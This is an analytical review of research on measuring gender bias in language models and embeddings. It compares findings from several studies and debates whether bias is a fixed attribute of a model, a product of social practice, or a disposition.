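| Everyone is a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All carpenters are men, all nurses are women | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half of each are women | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who checked only skew would give the second model a perfect score.

### From embeddings to applications

The association test measures stereotypes in an embedding without needing a finished product. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) checked whether its scores predict bias in systems built on that embedding. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, and made more and less stereotyped versions of each. They used each version in systems for two tasks. One system worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and they compared its performance on sentences that matched a stereotype and sentences that went against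 it. The other detected hateful tweets, and they compared its performance on tweets about men and tweets about women.

The association test did not reliably predict bias in applications. For pronouns, more stereotyped embeddings were moderately associated with more biased systems with word2vec, but not with fastText. For hate speech, there was no overall relationship in English or Spanish, and the relationship was negative in one Spanish condition.

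Before any alteration, the English hate speech detectors differed even in the direction of their bias. Precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should test the application itself.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two kinds of test had measured different stereotypes. The word lists for the association test covered subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun sentences were about jobs such as physician and secretary. With those lists, the correlation between the two scores was between −0.22 and 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. When Katô and Miyao took the word lists from the pronoun sentences instead, the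 correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.91.

Matching the lists did not make the test reliable for hate speech, where the correlations for gender ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a measure based on single words misses too much, because a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar dependence on data in language models. An internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in that bias when the researchers computed it on a different dataset. So far, an internal score can therefore replace a test of an application mainly when researchers already have that application's test data.

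### Short tests and realistic tasks

Language models produce text, so researchers can test that text instead of embeddings. Many of these tests use very short prompts. Lum and colleagues called them "trick tests" and compared them with three more realistic tasks, using the same 40 occupations in every test. In the short tests, models finished phrases such as "accountant is" or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. In the realistic tasks, they wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do the job, profiles of imaginary software users, and reading exercises for people learning English.

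The study covered three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three formulas in the short tests, but it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons across the realistic tasks. Picking one of the three models at random would usually do at least that well. Results also varied among the realistic tasks, so a good score for bedtime stories did not predict a good score for user profiles. Seven models from two families are a small sample, and the researchers wrote the prompts instead of collecting real ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a model for one job by its score on another.

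Wording matters too. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models about people with features such as a moustache or long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. They measured how far the pronoun probabilities moved:

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If the probability of "he" falls from 80 to 30 percent and that of "they" rises from 10 to 60 percent, the shift is 0.5. Most of the models had an average shift of about that size. Prompts that looked more like bias tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Forcing a choice often exaggerated the differences in probability.

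Gao and Kreiss describe this as a possible "testing mode", meaning a change in behaviour and not a hidden state inside the model. Part of it may simply be due to the wording of the prompts. One requests "the word" that comes to mind and another requests "the gendered pronoun", so a model should answer them differently.

### Three measurements of the same places

In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied how six models associate gender with 62 places in a city, from kitchens to sports fields. They first made the models choose whether men or women were more likely to be found in each place, asking 30 times per place. They then recorded the probabilities that the models gave to the words for men and women. Finally, they had GPT-4 write short stories set in each place and analysed what the characters did.

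| Measure | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Significant preference for one gender in 55 of 62 places |
| Word probabilities | No significant average lean in private or public places |
| How often each character performs the action, in stories with a man and a woman | Private: men 0.95, women 0.78. Public: men 0.93, women 0.68 |
| Role in the same stories, from 0 (dependent) to 3 (leader) | Private: men 2.05, women 2.07. Public: men 1.69, women 1.91 |

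The first two results are compatible because an association between kitchens and women can cancel out one between garages and men when the two are averaged. The stories are harder to summarise because men more often performed an action, but women had the more important roles in public places. Half of the men in the public stories were only observers, and a man who watches from a bench is still performing an action.

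Small changes to the forced-choice question had large effects. When Su and colleagues added "neither" as an option, GPT-3.5 chose it more than 80 percent of the time. They argue that the two-option question reveals a bias that the "neither" option hides, and report that the two versions agreed in nearly all comparable cases. But that comparison excludes 186 of 434 combinations of model and place because the model always answered "neither", and the two versions differ most in those cases.

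The order of the options also affected the answers. When "women" came first, the share of "men" in Llama 3 8B's answers differed by an average of 55 percentage points from its share under the other wordings. Temperature changed the measured strength of the bias. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (always the same answer), a small DeepSeek model scored 0.17 at a temperature of 1 and 0.94 at a temperature of 0, where even a slight preference decides every answer.

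Su and colleagues also compare the models' answers with real-world figures and conclude that the models amplify real differences. Men are about a third of nursing home residents in the United States, but the models gave "men" an average probability of only 2.2 percent. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the models were asked who is more likely to be there, and an accurate model should answer "women" every time. To test for amplification, the researchers would have to ask for a percentage or have the models describe many individual residents.

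They also tested three of the models on two practical tasks. Recommendations of facilities for a neighbourhood were supposed to be the same whether most residents were women or men, while descriptions of a place's typical users were supposed to match the real gender pattern. A gender-neutral answer would therefore be right in the first task but wrong in the second. Gender influenced GPT-4's recommendations, but its user profiles matched the real pattern only 13.5 percent of the time, mostly because the models kept the profiles gender-neutral.

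### Ten models and two experiments

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro gave ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 the same two tasks. In the first, they prompted the models to imagine the writer of childish, misspelled phrases such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" Twenty phrases had feminine content and 20 had masculine content, and three of each stated the writer's gender. Each model received every phrase ten times. In the second, the models rated from 1 to 7 whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They answered each version 50 times.

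In the table, an answer of "non-binary" counts as half a boy or half a girl.

| Model | Feminine phrases given to boys | Masculine phrases given to girls | Abuse: woman / man | Torture: woman / man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 16% | 20% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 9% | 5.32 / 7.00 | 6.94 / 6.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 28% | 1.48 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 1% | 4.87 / 7.00 | 6.74 / 7.00 |
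| Mistral Small 4 | 16% | 39% | 4.12 / 4.78 | 4.84 / 6.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 9% | 1.04 / 6.10 | 1.22 / 5.44 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16% | 14% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 32% | 4% | 7.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 25% | 0% | 1.00 / 7.00 | 5.08 / 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12% | 12% | 4.79 / 5.06 | 5.00 / 5.10 |

Eight of the ten models had a significant gender difference in at least one experiment. In the experiment that used phrases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 went against the stereotype more often for masculine content, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen did so more often for feminine content. The other five models had no significant difference in that experiment. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no longer significant without the phrases that stated the writer's gender.

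Results on the dilemmas were more uniform than the paper's title suggests. Seven of the ten models rated harming a man as significantly more acceptable than harming a woman for at least one kind of violence, and none did the reverse. The size of the gap varied, averaging 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. The other three models gave the same extreme answer every time. They may have no gender bias on this question, or the scale may not have extended far enough to show it.

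How refusals are counted also changes the measured bias. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. Bolzoni and Capraro left these refusals out, which gives a gap of 0.27 points. Counting each one as "strongly disagree" would raise the gap to about 1.5 points.

### Unstable scores or unstable models

Unstable bias scores may come from poor tests of a stable bias. Katô and Miyao's results for pronouns support this, since the disagreement disappeared once both tests covered the same jobs. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that nearly all occupations kept the same gender lean in Llama 3 8B when the prompting method changed. In *SPAGBias*, places with a significant gender lean also mostly kept the same direction across five wordings, with 77 to 96 percent agreement depending on the model. But a place counted as significant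 only if the combined answers to all five wordings leaned clearly one way, which favours places with consistent answers.

Bolzoni and Capraro defend their findings in a similar way. They used the same prompts for all ten models and nearly always the same kind of interface, so they attribute the differences to the models. Uniform methods make it unlikely that the differences come from how the researchers ran the tests, but the models might rank in a different order if the prompts were worded differently. Their paper cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which irrelevant changes to a prompt weakened or removed gender stereotypes.

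Lum and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to faulty tests. They applied the same formulas to the same occupations in three realistic tasks, and the ranking of the models still changed from task to task. Better tests may make some scores agree, but this result suggests that part of the variation comes from the task.

### What a single score can support

A single score is most useful for comparisons under fixed conditions. If a developer runs the same prompts at the same temperature before and after changing a model, and the gap from the same baseline falls from 30 points to 10, the change probably reduced that gap. This doesn't show that the model will now screen CVs fairly, or that it is less biased than a competitor's model tested with different prompts. The conflicting CV audits show that such comparisons can mislead.

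A large gap is also more informative than a gap of zero, because a model with no gap on one test can still show bias on another. GPT-5.5's 5-point gap on abuse shows that it treats women and men differently in at least one situation. DeepSeek V4-Flash had no gap in any of the dilemmas, but it assigned feminine phrases to boys eight times as often as masculine phrases to girls.

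## Is bias an attribute of a model or a product of continuing practice?

A bias test with fixed wording, temperature and baseline gives repeatable results, but people disagree about what it measures. On the attribute view, the bias belongs to the model. On the process view, people and software keep producing the bias through the way they record gender, choose labels and use the model, so the same parameters could produce a different bias if other people used the model.

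### The case for the attribute view

The best argument for the attribute view is that a trained model is fixed. Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 gets the same parameters, and the same prompt gives the same probabilities every time. Hafner and colleagues rely on this in their audit of 16 models when they treat even small differences in probability as meaningful. Sampling words from these probabilities adds randomness, but researchers can average it out over many runs.

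Auditors can also compare repeatable gender gaps across models and trace them to a model's maker. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found opposite gaps when Ministral and Gemma were given the same job adverts, so the difference must come from the models. Mistral and Google are the companies that could change them.

Bias can be an attribute of a model even if the gap varies with the setting. Braking distance is an attribute of a car, although cars take longer to stop on ice, and testers standardise the road and the speed to measure it. An attribute can also be more complicated than a single number. The *PNAS* hiring study found opposite gaps in mostly male and mostly female occupations, and both could come from one stable tendency to match people with stereotypical jobs.

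The comparison with cars works only if results under standard conditions fairly predict results under other conditions. Lum and colleagues found that the ranking of models by bias changed from one realistic task to the next, so a model that did well on one task could do badly on another.

### What the Berkeley admissions show about "sex alone"

A paired audit is meant to isolate gender by changing it and holding everything else constant. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that causal tests of this kind rest on a mistaken view of what sex is, because much of what they hold constant is part of it.

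In 1973, graduate programs at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better than men. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

An invented university with two departments can reproduce the overall figures without treating women and men differently in either department:

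| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to department A, which admits 60% | 600 | 375 |
| Applied to department B, which admits 20% | 400 | 625 |
| Admitted to A | 360 | 225 |
| Admitted to B | 80 | 125 |
| Admitted overall | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, represents the Berkeley case as a diagram. One arrow runs from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third from sex straight to admission. With S for sex, D for department and A for admission, the diagram corresponds to two equations:

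D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

The direct effect of sex in a department d is

P(A = 1 | do(S = woman), do(D = d)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = man), do(D = d))

where "do" means that someone sets the variable instead of just observing it. In the invented university, this effect is zero in both departments. Sex still affects admission, but only through the choice of department. Pearl treats the direct effect as the measure of intentional discrimination.

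This calculation assumes modularity, meaning that a researcher could change one of the equations without changing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object with an analogy to religion. If a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", then under modularity a researcher could switch all Catholics to a Saturday service at a synagogue and still treat "Catholic" as the same cause with the same other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the relation is constitutive rather than causal, like the relation of hydrogen and oxygen atoms to the water molecule they make up.

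Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the same is true of sex. Part of what it means socially to be a woman is that people think of mathematics as a subject for men, and that fewer women apply to study it. If women and men applied in equal numbers and nobody thought of mathematics as a subject for men, being a woman would mean something different. A calculation about that imaginary world may therefore be a poor guide to whether real admissions are discriminatory.

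A second argument concerns why sex discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes have no wider social importance. Rejecting women is worse because it adds to a pattern of expectations and disadvantages. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the causal test leaves out the pattern that makes a direct effect of sex worth worrying about.

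They do not conclude that Berkeley discriminated, and they accept that a verdict would also require a moral theory. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category as a better basis for that debate, but they do not draw one for Berkeley, so it is hard to judge whether such a diagram would make disagreements about the case easier to settle.

### Replies from researchers who use causal models

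Most of the replies concern race, but they also apply to gender. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that auditors who put a different name on a CV change a signal of race, not anybody's race. Similarly, an art dealer can't turn a forged painting into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see how far the price falls. This test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

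Weinberger accepts that such tests fail when too many things act as signals. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play in which a man took Hillary Clinton's part and a woman took Donald Trump's, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't rule out that Clinton's gender hurt her, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. Researchers could adjust the gestures to suit the new gender, but they would have no obvious place to stop. CVs are easier to test because a name can be the only signal that changes.

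Weinberger also argues that giving up on causal tests would severely weaken the law. A court has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone because of her race from one who rejects her out of personal dislike, and it can't do that if imagining her as a different race means changing everything about her.

Another reply is to study perceived race or gender, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe as the predominant approach in causal research on race. This approach suits studies of how a recruiter reacts to a name, but a recruiter's perception today cannot explain how an applicant got her qualifications.

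In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to keep both the causal test and the social account of what race and gender are. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, redness causes the pecking, even though nobody can change an object's redness without changing its particular shade. Gender could likewise be a summary of many lower-level features, such as names, appearance and social position. Changing someone's gender in the model means changing some of those features.

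The method requires what Mossé and colleagues call causal consistency, meaning that every way of making the change should have at least approximately the same effect. Crimson and scarlet, for example, must both make the bird peck. Gender may fail this condition, since changing the label on a CV and changing its wording had separate effects in the *PNAS* study. Under their framework, researchers must state which features they count as part of gender, so that others can disagree, but Mossé and colleagues do not claim to remove the need to choose.

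Two further proposals avoid the problem by addressing a different question. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) leaves the social category out of the diagram and changes at most one of the category's defining features. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which trace a difference back to earlier circumstances instead of directly setting one variable to a new value, and so do not assume modularity.

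The replies work best for narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether a model scores a particular CV lower under a woman's first name. The broader question of how biased the model is against women has no definite answer until somebody decides which features to change. Once they have decided, the result can still be a fixed fact about the model. The argument over Berkeley is about whether sex is a separable attribute of a person, and someone could deny that it is and still hold that bias is an attribute of a model.

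### Butler and Barad on how practice produces gender

The process view borrows from the American philosopher Judith Butler, who drew on J. L. Austin's theory of language. Austin noticed that some utterances perform actions instead of describing them. When a registrar pronounces two people married, the words marry them, but only because the registrar is repeating a formula that others recognise.

Butler argued in the 1990s that gender works through repetition too. Announcing "It's a girl" places a baby under norms about names, clothes and behaviour, even though it sounds like a report. Everyone repeats those norms, and the repetition makes gender look like an innate essence. In Butler's phrase, gender is "always a doing". People do not simply choose their gender, because the norms are older than any individual and others enforce them. The norms change when people repeat them in unexpected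 ways.

Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, extended the idea to material things. Light behaves as a wave or as particles depending on the apparatus that detects it. Barad concludes that an apparatus helps produce what it measures, and that each measurement draws a boundary between the observer and the observed.

A face classifier with two outputs is an easy example of performativity, because its design creates the division into "male" and "female". But the classifier doesn't determine a person's gender in the way that a registrar marries a couple. A non-binary person whom it labels "male" does not become a man, which is why the label can be called an error. Performativity explains the categories people live with more convincingly than it explains the effect of any single output.

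### Using performativity to explain AI

Nino and Lisi (2024), in *Exploring the Question of Bias in AI through a Gender Performative Approach*, argue that AI ethics should treat gender as a process rather than an individual feature. They apply this to COMPAS, software that several American states have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its developers divided offenders into eight male and eight female types, with names such as "socially marginalized" for men and "young antisocial, uneducated women". In their view, the software repeats patterns from past records to create types of criminal, then assesses new defendants against those types.

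The list of types shows that the designers decided in advance how gender could matter, but it is weak evidence of gender bias in the scores, because the disparity Nino and Lisi report is racial. They cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS was 77 percent more likely to classify Black people as high-risk. They give no comparable figure for women and men.

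*Rethinking Bias and Fairness in AI Through the Lens of Gender Studies*, a companion paper by Nino and Lisi, maintains that the technical and social sides of a system cannot be separated. It draws on a report for the campaign network European Digital Rights that criticised an "algorithm-centred view" of removing bias. Its recommendations include monitoring systems after release and designing them with the people they may harm. Someone who sees bias as an attribute of the model could accept both, but monitoring is more urgent if bias can change while the model stays the same.

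In *The Performativity of AI-powered Event Detection*, Drage and Frabetti (2023) argue that nobody can remove bias from event detection software in isolation from its clients. This software scans social media for unusual events, such as protests, and sends alerts. In 2015, police in Baltimore County used one such tool to find and arrest people with outstanding warrants at peaceful Black Lives Matter protests. What counts as "abnormal" depends partly on what the client wants to know, and the same alert can have different consequences depending on who receives it. An ambulance service might use it to plan a route around a crowd, while the police might use it to make arrests.

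The argument that bias is a product of continuing practice is strong for harm but weaker for a model's outputs. If a tool flagged gatherings of Black people twice as often as similar gatherings of white people, that difference would exist before any client acted on it, and changing the tool could reduce it. Drage and Frabetti could not measure such differences because the companies restrict access to their products, so they worked from patents, company publications and similar documents. They also accept that improving training data or labels can be the right approach elsewhere. Their study is about race, but hiring software is similar in that the employer helps determine the gender gap by setting the cut-off and deciding whether names stay visible.

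### Testing how language models define gender

Hafner and colleagues used Butler's ideas to audit how language models represent gender itself. Most research on gender bias instead looks for links between women or men and something else, such as occupations. The researchers cite a survey of 176 papers on language technology, more than 93 percent of which treated gender as binary. They tested versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral, ranging from 60 million to 70 billion parameters.

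The models received openings such as "The person who has testosterone is". The researchers recorded the probability of each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". They used ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female. One comparison takes the same ending after two matched openings:

log P("a man" | estrogen) − log P("a man" | testosterone)

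If the probabilities were 0.005 and 0.02, the result would be log 0.25, or about −1.39, meaning that "a man" is four times as likely after testosterone.

In the largest Llama and Mistral models, "a man" was the most likely ending after all five male characteristics and "a woman" after all five female ones. None of the five largest models from each family ranked another ending first. The largest T5 model gave all five of the other gender terms a lower probability than the typical noun in a set of 47 unrelated ones, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse", which suggests that it had barely learned that the terms describe people.

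Hafner and colleagues report that larger models link sex and gender more tightly, with a correlation of 0.89 between model size and their main score. That score compares the conventional ending with all the others, so it also rises when a model assigns low probability to rare words such as "genderqueer" and "two-spirit". A model could score above zero even if replacing testosterone with estrogen did not change its predictions. Comparing the same ending across two openings avoids this problem because the word's rarity cancels out. On this measure too, the link between "a man" and male characteristics became more consistent in larger models, so the finding probably holds, though 0.89 may overstate it.

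A second test measured how likely the models were to complete openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" with each of 110 illnesses. Compared with "a man", the transgender and non-binary terms raised the probability of mental illnesses more than that of physical ones. The term "a woman" did so only in the GPT-2 and RoBERTa families. Hafner and colleagues warn that a medical system built on such a model could mistake a transgender patient's physical illness for a mental one. They did not test a medical system, so their results show representational harm, and allocative harm remains a plausible risk.

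The theory behind this audit describes gender as a product of continuing practice, but the audit measures bias as an attribute of a model. It gives each model one set of prompts and records fixed probabilities. The theory and the method are compatible because a model can hold a fixed record of the norms in its training text while society keeps producing gender through repeated acts.

### How people read gender into a chatbot

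*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) added human readers. In October 2026, 1,060 people in the United States each had five three-minute text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, knowing that they were talking to an AI. Before each chat, the researchers instructed the model to come across at one of seven levels, from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), and randomly assigned a topic (sports, relationships, commuting or none). Afterwards the participants rated their partner on the same scale. The analysis covers 5,264 chats.

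Average ratings moved in the direction of the instructions but stayed closer to the middle of the scale. This is probably due in part to the scale itself, since anyone who disagrees with a label of 0 can only choose a higher number. A model told to be neither masculine nor feminine averaged 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3.

The topic mattered most when the instruction was masculine. Models with the same instruction seemed more masculine when the chat was about sports and less masculine when it was about relationships. One participant rated a chat partner as slightly masculine, despite its "very feminine" instruction, because it showed knowledge of mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". Another participant, a woman, treated football as a masculine cue and then remembered that she had watched a game the day before.

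Because Fadaei and colleagues assigned the topics at random, the effect of topic is good evidence that perceived gender depends on more than a model's parameters and instructions. The evidence that it also depends on the reader is weaker. Women rated the models as more masculine than men did at the middle levels, but the difference for the neutral instruction only just reached significance (p = 0.047). Women and men may also have written different messages and received different replies. Having many women and men rate the same transcript would show whether they perceive it differently.

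The study measured how masculine or feminine a chatbot seems, not whether it treats women and men differently, so it supports a process view of gender more directly than a process view of gender bias.

### Objections to the process view

The process view may spread responsibility too thinly, because if annotators, developers, employers and users all help to produce a gap, each can blame the others. A reasonable reply is that each party should be responsible for what it controls. An employer can move a cut-off, for example, but usually only the developer can retrain the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar approach when it held that Meta must monitor its advertising algorithm. Dividing responsibility this way works only if somebody assigns the duties, since advice to "monitor continuously" achieves little when nobody has the job. The attribute view can also misplace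 responsibility, if an employer buys a model with a good bias score and assumes that its own prompts and cut-offs no longer matter.

The process view may also be impossible to refute. Its defenders could say that a stereotyped answer repeats a norm, that an unstereotyped one disrupts it, and that a neutral one hides a male default. If the view fits every possible result, no result is evidence for it. Separating two claims avoids this problem. Butler's account of gender is a philosophical interpretation, and no test of a language model could overturn it. The claim that practice produces a model's bias is testable. If it is true, changing the practice should change the gap even when the parameters stay the same. Some results count against this claim, such as the stable gender leanings of occupations in Llama 3 8B.

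Engineers object, more practically, that they need a number to decide when a system is good enough to release, and that treating gender as a process doesn't give them one. The attribute view doesn't either, since a limit such as the 80% rule is a convention. Limits can also apply to a system in use. For example, Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice limits the gap in who sees housing adverts, and Meta has to keep meeting that limit whatever the model's parameters are. But checking every use is much more expensive than testing a model once, and the developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot know all the uses in advance.

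### Bias as a disposition

A glass is fragile even if it never leaves the shelf. Fragility is a disposition, a lasting property that shows itself only under certain conditions, such as a fall. Bias could be a disposition of a model in the same sense. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and e for the setting, which includes the task, the prompt, the inputs and the cut-off. The gender gap then depends on both:

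gap = h(θ, e)

On the simplest attribute view, e makes little difference and each model has roughly one gap. On the dispositional view, the parameters fix a gap for every setting, including settings that nobody has tried. The table shows women's advantage over men, in points, for two invented models:

| | Scoring one CV at a time | Choosing between two CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | +14 |
| Model B | −3 | −1 |

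Model A has the smaller gap in one setting and the larger gap in the other. Changing the setting changes model A's gap by 14 points and model B's by 2. Because the setting doesn't affect every model equally, an auditor needs to know the model and the setting together. The models in Rozado's audit behaved somewhat like model A.

This view can include too much. Most assistants will favour women if a prompt tells them to. If every possible instruction counts as a setting, every model has a disposition to every bias, and the word stops being useful. Somebody has to decide which settings are ordinary enough to count, which requires knowing how people use the system.

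Some gender bias also lies outside the model. In the University of Limerick experiment, people paid an AI agent less when it presented as female, which the agent's parameters can't explain. The process view accounts for this case because users are part of the practice.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about use, retraining and repair:

| | Attribute view | Process view | Dispositional view |
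|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen model in two settings | Roughly the same gap in both | Gaps may differ or reverse, and may drift as people adapt | Gaps may differ or reverse, but each returns when its setting returns |
| Retraining | The gap changes with the parameters and then stays put | The gap may come back if the new data come from the same practice | Gaps may change in some settings and not in others |
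| Repair | Correct the model once | Change how people record, label and use the data, and keep checking | Correct the model and retest it in every ordinary setting |

If a model's gender gap differs between two settings, that counts against the simplest attribute view, but it does not show whether bias is a disposition of the model or a process. An employer could test this by using a frozen model for three months, with names visible in the first month, hidden in the second and visible again in the third. The test needs new applicants, because rerunning the first month's CVs would repeat the same calculation and produce the same gap. If women had begun to apply under their initials in the meantime, the third month's gap could differ from the first, as the process view allows. If similar applicants kept arriving and the old gap returned, a disposition would be the simpler explanation. An audit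 that tests a model once, with one batch of CVs, cannot make this comparison.

When a model is retrained, the process view is most plausible if the firm's decisions affect its next training data, as the theory of performative prediction describes. It has less to explain when a developer retrains on data the model did not influence. OLMo 3 wrote about more women after post-training, but it was still least likely to write about a woman in the most male-dominated occupations. This uneven change fits the idea of bias as a disposition better than the idea of bias as a single gap that moves up or down.

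Failed attempts to remove gender from embeddings show that a correction can satisfy one measure and leave much of the bias in place. The remaining associations were still in the model's numbers, so these failures do not show that the bias lies outside the model. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing a model's activations. Their result is some of the best evidence for treating bias as something inside a model that developers can correct, though the edit does not remove any bias in the wording of the CVs.
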